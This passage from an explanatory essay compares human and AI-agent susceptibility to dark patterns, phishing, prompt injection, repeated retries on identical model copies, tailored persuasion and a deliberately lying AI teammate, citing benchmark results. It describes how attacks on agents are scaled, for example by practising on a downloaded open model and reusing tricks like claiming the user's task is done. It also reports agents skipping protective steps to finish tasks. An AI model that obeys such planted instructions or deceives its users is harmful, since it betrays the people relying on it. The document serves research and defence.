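### What the agents had been asked to do

The two teams put claims about other customers in different places. In SusBench, they appeared beside offers unrelated to the task, such as a free trial with a "No, thanks" button underneath. An agent trying to add a jacket to a basket has no reason to take the trial, however popular it is.

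Some tricks in DECEPTICON concerned the choice the user had left to the agent. One task was to buy the best air fryer, with a pop-up warning that one of the air fryers was about to disappear. An agent deciding which product is best may well treat popularity or a discount as evidence, as a person might.

This also makes some of the failures debatable. One agent was clearly wrong to choose an air fryer because it was "on sale", since both options cost the same after the discount. But an agent that picks the product with more buyers, when it knows little else about either, is not obviously wrong. Cuvin and colleagues test the outcome rather than the reasoning, and when they later warned agents about these tricks, they told the agents to pick any other item.

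People faced the same vague instructions and fell for such claims only 18% of the time, probably because experience had taught them to discount them. A shopper who has seen hundreds of countdown timers knows the offer will still be there tomorrow, and several participants in SusBench described closing pop-ups by reflex for that reason. So the gap between people and agents on these tricks seems real, but it depends on agents having to make a judgment that a specific shopping list would have made for them.

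The category of unwanted steps also differs between SusBench and DECEPTICON. In SusBench, the typical case was a large "Download the app" button above a smaller "Continue on web". In DECEPTICON, the category included preselected premium options and cookie notices, which are closer to the first row of the table.

Four of the six agents in DECEPTICON had standing instructions not to interact with "useless" parts of a page, such as login and donation boxes. This may have put them at a disadvantage, because an agent that follows the instruction literally might leave a donation in the basket when it ought to remove it.

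In SusBench, some pages hid an extra fee behind a line of text, and the researchers counted a failure if the shopper never clicked on that line. By this measure, 82% of people failed. Under this scoring, a shopper who didn't care about the fee would have counted as deceived, and so would an agent whose user had given it no budget.

SusBench's overall averages also combine tricks that almost nobody falls for with one that almost everybody does. Every person and nearly every agent coped with a brightly coloured button next to a plain one. Tricks like this pull the averages together without showing who is more gullible. People avoided preselected options 44% of the time and one agent only 13%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making many comparisons. Each figure rests on a few dozen attempts, so the study could have missed a fairly large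 gap and doesn't show that people and agents are equally good at avoiding these tricks.

Together, the two studies suggest that an agent with precise instructions avoids ordinary shopping tricks about as often as a young, experienced online shopper does. The agent probably does worse when it has to choose between products or work out that it should refuse something its instructions don't mention.

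### The same mistake for different reasons

In SusBench, some failures depended on whether the agent read the page's code. Two of the agents saw only screenshots, while the other three also read the code. The screenshot agents avoided 66% of pop-up advertisements, and the others avoided between 93% and 100%. People, who also rely on sight, avoided 86%. Several pop-ups had a close button that was hard to see but could be located in the code.

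The order changed for advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons. The screenshot agents avoided 84% of them, people avoided 60%, and two of the agents that read code avoided fewer than half. On a Starbucks page, the software drew a box around a fake button but left out the small word "Advertisement" above it, so the model may have mistaken the button for the real one.

A person and a screenshot agent that both miss a faint close button have arguably made the same mistake for a similar reason. But nobody looking at the whole page would make the mistake with the box, which happened because the software had separated the button from its label. That is a fault in how the agent takes in the page, and it doesn't show that the model misunderstands advertising.

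Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, looked for causes in the agents' reasoning. (A GUI, or graphical user interface, is the buttons and menus on a screen.) They built websites that resembled Amazon, Instagram and YouTube, each with one of 16 tricks, and had six agents use them. They then had 22 people use the same sites and asked them afterwards to explain what they had done.

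People and agents had trouble with many of the same tricks, including settings that shared their data by default and questions with confusing double negatives, but the explanations differed. People skimmed, and several said they looked for anything that "jumps out". Because websites usually require an account, some people created one they didn't need.

No agent recognised more than six of the 16 tricks, and most recognised only three or four. When they did notice a trick, they often did nothing about it. The agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noticed that a box consenting to share information was already ticked, and one wrote that it therefore didn't "need to interact with that one". The Claude 3.7 agent also noticed that an item was in the basket twice, but went on to pay. In the same situation, 70% of people removed the extra item. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents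 put completing the task first and skip any protective step that takes extra work.

The agents also avoided many tricks without recognising them. One ignored an emotional sales pitch only because it had picked the first reasonably priced product on the page. This is a reason to be careful with avoidance rates, since such an agent might fail if the products were in a different order.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' stated reasons may not be what produced their choices, and people's explanations after the fact have the same weakness. Still, the behavior of people and agents supports part of the account. People noticed when the basket didn't match what they wanted and corrected it, and the agent didn't, although it had seen the same basket.

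### People supervising an agent

If people and agents fail for different reasons, they might catch each other's mistakes. Tang and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's Operator agent, which had done best on its own. It had avoided the trick on 11 of the 16 sites and asked its user for confirmation on the other five, while the three agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had each failed on six.

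Each participant did eight tasks alone and watched a recording of Operator doing the other eight. They could pause the recording or skip the rest of the task if they disagreed with what Operator was doing. Averaged over the 16 sites, people avoided the trick 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. They did better as supervisors on ten sites, the same on four and worse on two. Only about 11 people saw each site in each condition, so one person's choice could move a site's figure by about nine percentage points.

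On the five sites where Operator had stopped to ask, people working alone avoided the tricks about a third of the time on average, and supervisors did so a little over half the time. Operator's questions helped overall, but on one site, which implied that visitors had to register, only a quarter of supervisors avoided registering, compared with 40% of people working alone.

Supervisors also paid less attention to the page, following the agent's choice without looking at the alternatives. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent acted as it did. One participant at first accepted the bag Operator had picked, then admitted they would not have chosen it. Many of the gains came from people stopping the task as soon as something looked odd, for instance when the agent didn't scroll through the terms and conditions. Supervising a recording is also easier than supervising a live agent,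 which may run for an hour with nobody watching.

### Whether more capable agents resist better

In DECEPTICON, neither larger models nor more reasoning made the tricks less effective. Cuvin and colleagues compared four sizes of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL. The tricks worked around 40% of the time on the smallest and 73.7% of the time on the largest. When they let Gemini 2.5 Flash use more tokens for reasoning, the tricks' success rate rose from about 38% to 71.2%. For OpenAI's o3, the rate barely changed with more reasoning effort, rising from 67.2% to 70.2%.

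The air fryer task suggests how extra reasoning could do harm. When allowed only a little reasoning, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought a different model. When allowed much more, it also closed the pop-up, but its reasoning later treated the pop-up as a possible sign that the product was worthwhile. This is a single example that the researchers chose.

A less alarming explanation for the effect of model size is that smaller models may encounter fewer of the tricks. An agent that never reaches the checkout can't fall for a trick there, and the smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, compared with 38.6% for the largest.

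Ersoy and colleagues saw this effect in an experiment with four mock websites and 14 kinds of dark pattern. A single dark pattern worked 41% of the time across six agents, ranging from 12.1% to 72.3% depending on the agent. The agents that were best at completing tasks fell for the most tricks. Agent-E had the lowest rate, but in three-quarters of the cases where it avoided the trick, it also failed the task. Recordings showed weak agents getting stuck in loops at a pop-up or giving up before they reached the trick.

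Neither study separates the two effects. Doing so would require counting only the attempts in which an agent reached the trick and could have continued. SusBench came closer by excluding the few attempts in which a person or agent never responded to the trick. It found GPT-5 and the older models about equally susceptible, so greater capability has not reliably protected agents, but the evidence that it makes them more susceptible is weak. The newest model in any of these experiments was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with its successors.

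### Attack rates without a human baseline

Ersoy and colleagues presented their study at a security conference in 2026, and the conference published the reviewers' summary with it. The reviewers accepted the study but noted that it had no human baseline. They wrote that the problem would be "perhaps less concerning" if people fell for the same tricks about as often as the agents did.

The researchers agreed and explained that they couldn't use a figure from earlier studies of people because those studies used different tricks, page designs and tasks. To get a proper baseline, they would have to recruit people who represent the population in age, education and internet use, and test them on the same websites without making them suspicious.

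A 41% rate is higher than the rate for people on either SusBench's or DECEPTICON's pages, but agents on SusBench's pages came close to 41% and matched people there. The same figure could therefore describe agents that are as careful as people or much less careful, depending on how hard the pages are. Most published attack rates for AI systems are ambiguous in the same way, including the restructuring email's 50% success rate against ChatGPT.

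Two studies with human baselines drew them from narrow groups. SusBench's shoppers were all between 18 and 37 and shopped online at least once a week. Earlier experiments, including Luguri and Strahilevitz's, found that less educated people were more susceptible, and others found the same for older consumers. An agent that does as well as a university student may therefore do better than an older or less educated user.

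### How often people fall for phishing

In phishing, an attacker sends a message that impersonates a trusted sender. Researchers have measured people's responses on a large scale, but have not tested AI agents in the same studies.

In a study published in 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Click rates depended heavily on the message. Only 1.8% of staff followed a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% followed one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end, more than half had clicked on at least one.

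The study mainly tested whether training works. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course were no less likely to click on a simulated phishing email than those who had taken it long before. The researchers also randomly assigned staff to no training or to one of several kinds that appeared when they clicked. The trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's, partly because most people spent a minute or less on the training page and many closed it immediately. Staff who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click later, but people who finish such exercises are probably more careful to begin with.

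In an earlier study, published in 2022, Daniele Lain and colleagues followed more than 14,000 employees of a Swiss company for 15 months. They found that training shown after a click didn't make people more resistant to phishing, and might have made them less so.

Warnings helped agents in DECEPTICON more than training helped hospital staff. When Cuvin and colleagues described the types of trick to four agents in advance, the tricks' average success rate fell by 12 percentage points. When they told the agents which type the page contained, it fell by about 29 points, though the tricks still worked 39% to 50% of the time. The comparison is unfair to the staff, who had only a general lesson, often weeks earlier, whereas the agents had the warning in front of them at every step. In the second test, the researchers also assumed a detector that never made a mistake.

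People are more likely to click on phishing emails that are tailored to them. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues with 101 participants, 12% of those who received ordinary phishing emails clicked, compared with 54% of those who received emails that a language model had written using information it had found about them. Emails written by human experts did equally well.

Most clicks don't lead to a loss, but Americans told the FBI they had lost $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024. About 21,000 cases of business email compromise accounted for $2.8 billion of this, or around $129,000 per case. This category includes scams in which someone poses as a chief executive and requests an urgent transfer. There were nine times as many reports that the FBI classed simply as phishing or spoofing, and they accounted for about $70 million.

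### Prompt injection beside phishing

No official body publishes comparable loss figures for prompt injection, and Ersoy and colleagues say such attacks are still poorly documented outside the laboratory. However, measured success rates from 2026 are available.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. They tried to get an agent to do something harmful without any sign of it in its reply to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In February 2026, Anthropic published results for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker's first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through the screen with no extra safeguards, and no attempts succeeded when it worked in a restricted coding environment.

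| Test | Who or what faced it | What counted as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated phishing, UC San Diego Health | 19,500 staff | Clicking a link in one email | 1.8% to 30.8%, depending on the email |
| Ordinary and personalised phishing, 2024 | 101 people | Clicking a link in one email | 12% and 54% |
| Public competition, 2026 | 13 models | A harmful action hidden from the user | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
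| Anthropic's test, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 using a screen | Following the planted instruction | 17.8% of first attempts |

Somebody could read this table as showing that agents have become harder to fool than hospital staff. It doesn't, for several reasons.

The rates measure different things. Ho and colleagues sent each email once to thousands of people and divided clicks by recipients. Competitors in the public contest attacked the same models repeatedly and could change the wording each time. Most of their attempts were presumably failed experiments, so a low success rate per attempt does not guarantee that a persistent attacker will fail. In a comparable human test, a fraudster would phone the same clerk a thousand times, and the clerk would forget each call before the next.

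The consequences also differ. An employee who clicks on a link may still close the page before typing a password, whereas an attack on an agent counted as successful only when the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. A comparable human rate would include only people who gave up a password or sent money, and it would be lower than the rates in the first two rows.

For both people and AI agents, the figures also show that the message and the setting matter more than any general level of gullibility. The email about vacations got 17 times as many clicks as the one about Outlook, and the same model's rate rose from 0% to 17.8% when it moved from code to a screen. Differences this large within each group make comparing the groups' averages fairly meaningless.

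Prompt injections differ from phishing emails because many injections address the software directly. The restructuring email that worked on ChatGPT is a better candidate for a fair test. A company could send it to its employees, with the passage for AI assistants reworded as a request to the reader, and count how many submit a colleague's details.

For ordinary phishing, the experimenter could give people and agents the same inbox, but would need a measure of failure other than opening a link. Opening links is often part of an agent's job, and an agent that summarises its user's email might follow every link in it. It would then fail all ten of the UC San Diego tests without having believed any of the emails. A more useful measure would be whether it entered the user's password on the linked page.

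## Many tries and identical copies

A clerk who gets a call from the same fraudster every day soon recognises his voice. Someone attacking a chatbot can start a new conversation with a model that has no record of the last attempt. The attacker may be able to do this hundreds of times, and a message that works on one copy of the model may work on every other copy. So even if the clerk and the chatbot are equally likely to give way on the first try, the chatbot can be much easier to exploit.

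### The chance that one try succeeds

Suppose that a message works with probability *p* each time the attacker sends it, and that no attempt affects the next. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 1%, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 have a 95% chance.

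The formula also applies to people if the attacker spreads the attempts among them. If he emails 20 employees and each has a 5% chance of falling for it, the chance that at least one does is 64%, and one password may be all he needs. But each attempt leaves him one fewer employee to try, and anyone who reports the email can get it removed from the others' inboxes.

Repeated attempts work much less well on one person than on a chatbot that forgets each attempt. Suppose a clerk has a 5% chance of believing the first call, and each failed call halves the chance for the next. Even unlimited calls would then succeed only about 10% of the time. A chatbot with a 5% chance of being fooled on every attempt would be fooled at least once in 100 tries about 99% of the time.

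Memory doesn't always protect people, though. By the time the caller made his worst requests, the restaurant managers had already agreed to earlier ones. Romance fraud takes weeks because it relies on the victim remembering the scammer fondly.

### Why real attacks fall short of the formula

Developers and security firms now publish success rates for repeated prompt injections, so the formula can be checked against them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures for two later models. The fourth column below gives the formula's result for each first-try rate.

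| Model | Success on one try | Number of tries | Predicted if tries were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

Retrying helped the attacker every time, but always by less than the formula predicts. The most likely reason is that the first-try rate is an average over situations that differ a lot. For example, if attacks on an agent succeed 40% of the time on one of its ten kinds of task and never on the other nine, the average first-try rate is 4%. From that average, the formula predicts a 98% success rate after 100 tries. The actual rate would be 10%, because retries can succeed only on the one vulnerable kind of task.

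Attempts can also be too similar to each other. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same message can fail once and succeed later. Beyond that randomness, the attacker has to vary the message, and rewording it may not change it much. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked one small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection and attacked both versions in new ways. On 40 tasks chosen because simple attacks already worked there, the new attacks succeeded on up to 19 against the version trained on the larger collection and up to 11 against the other.

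In three of the four such comparisons the researchers ran, the larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence. They think that once a tool finds a trick, such as telling the agent that its user's task is already finished, it reuses the trick with new wording. Thousands of successful attacks may then contain only a handful of different tricks, and training on them leaves other weaknesses open, much as training on one kind of ring left KataGo vulnerable to the next.

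The agent did much better after the researchers rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques and trained the agent to check each action against its user's request. But an attacker who kept rewriting the message over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

Filters and other safeguards make each attempt less likely to work, so an attacker needs more attempts. According to VentureBeat, safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 33 of them instead of 10 for an even chance of success. That is still not many, but it gives a provider that watches for repeated attacks more time to notice and ban the account.

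Rate limits can stop an attack that nobody has recognised. Willison (2026) discusses a case in which people sent about 6,000 attack emails to one AI assistant. All of them failed, and the volume got the mail account suspended. If each email had a 1 in 2,000 chance of working, there would be only a 5% chance of all 6,000 failing, so the true chance per email was probably lower. This estimate applies only to emails like the ones people sent. Willison warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed, and he wouldn't use such a system where one success could do irreversible damage.

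How much retrying helps an attacker now depends heavily on the model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in Gray Swan's comparison of many models, prompt injections succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant, and 94.3% of the time on an open model from Nvidia.

### Practising on a private copy

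Open models have another disadvantage, which is that anyone can download one and attack it on their own computer, with no rate limit and nobody watching. The copy doesn't change unless the attacker changes it, and he can use its internal numbers to guide the search, as the researchers who optimised strings of tokens did. He can then send only the message that worked to an agent built on the same model.

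An attacker targeting a closed model has to send his failed attempts to the provider's servers. He may be able to practise on an open model and hope that the attack transfers, but he can't be certain that the two models match exactly.

Con artists also practise on earlier victims. A story that worked on one accounts department may well work on another, though each listener is different and some will report it.

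### A thousand people and a thousand agents

Suppose an attacker sends one message to 1,000 people, each of whom has a 1% chance of falling for it, independently of the others. He sends another message to 1,000 identical agents, which have a 1% chance of all falling for it and a 99% chance of all resisting. On average, he gets 10 victims in each case.

The spread of outcomes is very different. With people, the attacker is almost certain (99.996%) to get at least one victim, but he would get more than 20 in fewer than two campaigns in a thousand, and his chance of getting everyone is 1 in 10<sup>2000</sup>. With the agents, he gets none of them 99% of the time and all of them 1% of the time.

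Whether the identical agents or the people are the greater risk depends on what the attacker wants. If one stolen password would let him into a company's network, the agents are much safer, because he fails 99 times out of 100. But a bank that could survive ten fraudulent transfers but not a thousand would be safer with the people.

The comparison changes again if the attacker can test messages first. Suppose he has 100 messages, each with an independent 1% chance of working. Trying them all on 1,000 people would take 100,000 emails, and about 634 people would fall for at least one if nobody learned anything along the way. With identical agents, he can try the messages on one copy until something works, then send that message to the rest. The expected number of victims is the same, but he sends at most 1,100 messages. If he tests the first 100 on a private copy, nobody else sees them.

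Real agents are less uniform than this. They have different instructions, tools and users, and because of random sampling, one copy may resist a message that another obeys. The restructuring email worked on ChatGPT half the time, so about half of a thousand copies in the same circumstances would probably have obeyed it.

People's responses aren't fully independent either. Everyone in a company gets the same vacation policy, so a convincing email about it raises the risk for all of them at once. The chance that at least one of 20 employees clicks is 31% for the email with the lowest click rate in the hospital study and nearly 100% for the one with the highest.

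Identical copies also help the defender. A developer who fixes one copy can fix them all the same day, whereas the hospital had to train its staff individually and gained very little. But the fix may not help much if it covers only the reported wording.

### An adversary trained on a model of people

An attacker can't reset a person or download a copy, so ordinary experience of con artists doesn't show how well people would resist the kind of search that attackers run against machines. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came close to running such a search on people.

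Training an adversary directly on people would have taken far too long, so the researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate human players. Using recordings of people playing a simple game, it learned to predict each player's next move from the moves and rewards so far. The researchers then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first towards a chosen behaviour. In the first game, they trained candidate adversaries for up to 900,000 iterations. Finally, they let the adversary control the game for new human players.

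In that game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. The adversary's goal was to get them to choose one particular square, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each, so it couldn't influence them by putting more rewards on the target square. After learning from 484 people's choices, it played against 157 new people, who chose the target square 70% of the time. The expected rate without any influence is about 50%.

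The adversary did this mainly by timing the rewards. It put rewards on the target square when a player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was about to choose the target and so wouldn't see them. When a player tended to try the other square once and then switch back, the adversary waited and placed the reward just after the switch.

The second game was a test of self-control over 350 rounds. Players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The 139 people who saw the symbols in an order chosen by the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw them in random order. Dezfouli and colleagues concede that this is a modest effect, but the adversary could only rearrange the symbols and received no information about the individual player.

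In the third game, which involved trust, a player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any of it with a partner. The investment tripled, and the partner decided how much to give back. Playing the partner, an adversary trained to earn as much as possible took significantly more from 209 players than a partner that repaid at random. It gave back generous shares early, especially to cautious players, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to make the two sides' earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them.

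Investment fraudsters use the same strategy. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports that romance scammers let victims make small gains on a fake trading site, and often let them withdraw real money, before pressing for larger sums. The adversary learned a version of this strategy from records of how people invest, with no description of fraud to copy.

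These experiments are strong evidence that the method used to beat KataGo, training an opponent against a fixed target, also works on people when a good enough model of them is available. But the particular exploits don't carry over. In the game with two squares, Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a simple learning algorithm, and it got the algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time. The same adversary's rate was only 58% against simulated people, and the adversary trained on people had a rate of 55% against the algorithm.

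It is less clear that the players were making mistakes. Players in the first game saw rewards only on the square they chose, and on that evidence the target square looked better, so a sensible player might have chosen it just as often. Players also had little at stake, earning 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each smiling face.

The adversary did worse against real people (70%) than against the network that imitated them (76%). Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of players may have differed. They also point out that an adversary may push players into situations that never came up in ordinary play, where the imitation is poor. Relying on an imitation is a serious handicap for anyone attacking a person this way, but someone attacking a downloaded language model can practise on the model itself.

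### A dishonest teammate

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, tried a similar attack on groups. Teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant. In each round, they gave their own answers, saw the assistant's, discussed them, and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and the players then saw the correct answer.

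For ten rounds, the assistant was honest and right 75% of the time. For the other 15, it tried to lower the score by choosing when to lie. When it lied, it sided with the most accurate player so far, if that player was wrong. It had to lie sparingly, because the teams would stop trusting an assistant that was often wrong.

The assistant planned these choices using a model of how people's trust changes. For 12 teams, the model was a formula based on psychological theory, and for 13 it was a neural network trained on earlier teams' behaviour. Scores fell with both, but the drop was statistically significant only with the neural network (p < 0.01, against p = 0.12 with the formula).

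The students learned to distrust the assistant, but only after it had done most of the harm. They didn't learn which of their human teammates to trust. Some of the harm may have had nothing to do with the attacker's timing, since any team would do worse after a helpful assistant became unreliable. A third group with an assistant that gave wrong answers at random would have shown how much the planning added. The gap between the two attackers was significant, which suggests that the planning added something.

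Musaffar and colleagues also replayed the games to four language models. The models saw the same answers, the players' discussion and the record of who had been right, and had to divide the points. They did about as well as the students overall, and the attack significantly lowered all four models' scores. The two reasoning models' scores fell most, partly because they had been higher before the attack.

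This is one of the few cases in which people and models faced the same attack, and it worked on both. It may have worked for a similar reason, since it is sensible to trust somebody after a run of good answers, and the assistant exploited that trust. But the attacker's task was unusually easy, because everyone learned the right answer after each question and the attacker could track its own reputation. Musaffar and colleagues think the attack would be largely ineffective in the real world.

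### Persuasion in bulk

Attackers can also use identical copies of an AI model as callers that never tire. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive such a caller might be. People in Britain rated their agreement with a political position, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

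The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, were paid to research them, and could win £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders did reliably better than the AI, even after some of them had practised against it.

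The AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very closely how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true, and listeners mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up.

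In another experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21.

In a follow-up five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising chats, neither the AI nor the human fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

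So the AI argues better than people do, but it hasn't found anything like a jailbreak for the human mind. A well-read person with unlimited time could do nearly everything it did. The difference is that one organisation can now hold many more of these conversations at once, and a 13-point shift that fades would still matter in the last week of a campaign.

### A week with a false friend

Fraud depends on trust as well as arguments. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. They mapped one operation of about 300 people, where 87% of the staff worked only on finding targets and building relationships with them by text.

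These scammers can't keep retrying a failed approach on the same person forever, so they contact huge numbers of people, find out who is lonely and has money, and drop the rest. This is the human version of repeated attempts, since a story that fails on nearly everyone can still make money if enough people hear it.

To see whether software could take over the conversations, Gressel and colleagues told 22 participants that they would chat with two people for seven days. One was a language model set up to text like a person. Participants reported trusting the model more than the human operator (p = 0.007), and they did what it asked 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human.

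Twenty-two people is a small sample, and a different human operator might have done better. But the result is hard to explain by how much the model wrote, since it was imitating the way people text. Over a week of friendship, warmth and patience may matter more than facts, and a model can be patient with any number of people at once, so scammers could hire fewer workers. Popular safety filters caught none of the conversations, presumably because befriending someone looks harmless.

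### Messages for one particular brain

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the picture experiments with both hurried and unhurried viewers, fears media that an AI tailors to one person. In his 2023 talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, he said that he sometimes loses two hours to scrolling through Twitter, which only rearranges existing posts. If an AI could generate video, sound and text live for his own brain, based on his online history, he thinks, "I wouldn't stand a chance". He takes altered pictures as a sign that such control over a neural system is possible.

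But those pictures only nudged people's choices and did not control them. They were also the same for everyone, so they provide little evidence about tailoring. Evidence on tailored messages is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another, by Hackenburg's group, in which personalisation added little.

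But those experiments tailored a message once, using a profile, while Sohl-Dickstein worries about a system that keeps learning from one person's reactions. The recommendation software behind a social media feed already has some of what an attacker would need. Someone who scrolls past 300 posts a day supplies about 110,000 reactions a year, each of which reveals a little about what holds their attention. That is well below the number of iterations used to train the adversary in the game with two squares, and the person changes in the meantime. But a feed can also pool what it learns from millions of similar users, so it doesn't start from nothing with each one.

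A long search could therefore probably produce larger effects than those measured, but nobody knows how much larger. Holding someone's attention is also easier than getting them to hand over a password, and success at one doesn't imply success at the other.

### MKULTRA

The CIA began MKULTRA in 1953 to find dependable ways to control people, partly from fear that the Soviet Union and China had learned to brainwash prisoners. Over the next decade or so, it paid for 149 subprojects on drugs, hypnosis, electric shocks and other methods, by the count CIA director Stansfield Turner gave the Senate in 1977. Some researchers gave LSD to people who didn't know they were taking it.

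The programme did great harm. Frank Olson, an army scientist, fell to his death from a New York hotel window nine days after the CIA secretly drugged him. Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran the programme, eventually concluded that the drugs and techniques affected individuals too unpredictably to be useful in operations.

One of the researchers, the Montreal psychiatrist Ewen Cameron, attempted something like a reset. With CIA funding in the late 1950s, he used intensive electric shocks and weeks of drugged sleep to break down his patients' habits of thought, then played them recorded messages over and over. Many lost years of memories. The messages did not reliably produce new behaviour, and because the damage was permanent, he couldn't try again on the same patient from the same starting point.

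MKULTRA's failure is reasonable evidence that no simple drug or phrase works on everyone. The CIA had money, secrecy and years to look, and even a much weaker method than it hoped for would have been a human equivalent of the universal strings that worked on chatbots. The evidence has gaps, because the agency's director, Richard Helms, ordered the programme's files destroyed in 1973 and what survives is mostly financial paperwork. But a dependable method would have been valuable enough to leave some trace in later operations, and none has come to light.

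MKULTRA, however, was a very small and badly run search. Its researchers tried crude methods on limited numbers of people, often without proper controls, and had no way to test thousands of small variations and keep the ones that worked. The adversary in the trust game had a model of its targets and a precise measure of success, and it found a way to exploit them in a ten-round game. The CIA's failure is therefore strong evidence that no single method works on everyone, but only weak evidence that a system couldn't manipulate one person after learning their habits over several years.

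## Whether an unfamiliar way of failing makes AI less trustworthy

A company will usually let a new employee approve payments after some months without trouble. An AI agent could build up a record of the same length in an afternoon. Krueger thinks the agent's record should count for less than the employee's, partly because AI systems fail in ways that people don't.

### Krueger's argument

Krueger's quick blog post *Reasons not to trust AI* responds to people who argue from behaviour alone that AIs are more trustworthy than humans. Most people get nervous when they lie and struggle to act normally, and Krueger suggests that this may have evolved alongside our ability to spot lies. So if someone seems honest on a video call, that is some evidence of honesty. An AI that behaved the same way would give much weaker evidence, because it doesn't share that history. Similarly, a person who passes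 the bar exam probably has the knowledge to practise law, but Krueger thinks a pass by an AI is a weaker sign.

His argument from adversarial inputs has four steps:

1. AI systems fail on inputs that wouldn't mislead a person.
2. They do so because their concepts differ from ours, even when they seem to have grasped a concept well.
3. People can't predict where such concepts will go wrong.
4. Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of trustworthiness in an AI than in a person.

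He also points out that developers train AIs to act in ways people approve of, so an AI's friendly manner is partly a product of that training. Customers discount a salesman's friendliness for the same reason. The training would be a reason for caution even if AIs had exactly our concepts.

Some inputs, such as meaningless strings, rings on a Go board and many altered pictures, defeat machines but not people. Others, such as false pretexts, work on both, and they seem to work better on recent chatbots than odd-looking text does. So Krueger's argument rests on only some of the known failures, but those could be enough if they show that the system's concepts are unlike ours.

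### Strange concepts or poor eyesight

The commenter who asked Krueger whether the failures come from concepts or from sensory processing thought the answer affects how worried we should be. Engineers may be able to fix a fault in how a system takes in data, and the commenter thought such a fault less likely to cause misbehaviour in the long run. A mismatch in concepts might be impossible to fix. The commenter's example of a fault in processing was prompt injection through images, which might work because a model trusts pictures and text to different degrees. Similarly, a person with ordinary concepts who sometimes hears voices that aren't there, but has never seen things that aren't there, might trust their eyes more than their ears.

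One way to tell an input problem from a flaw in what a system has learned is to ask whether the failure remains when the system has all the relevant information. By that test, glitch tokens are an input problem, while KataGo's trouble with rings comes from what it has learned about surrounded groups. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the KataGo blunder in *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, and that example does support their case.

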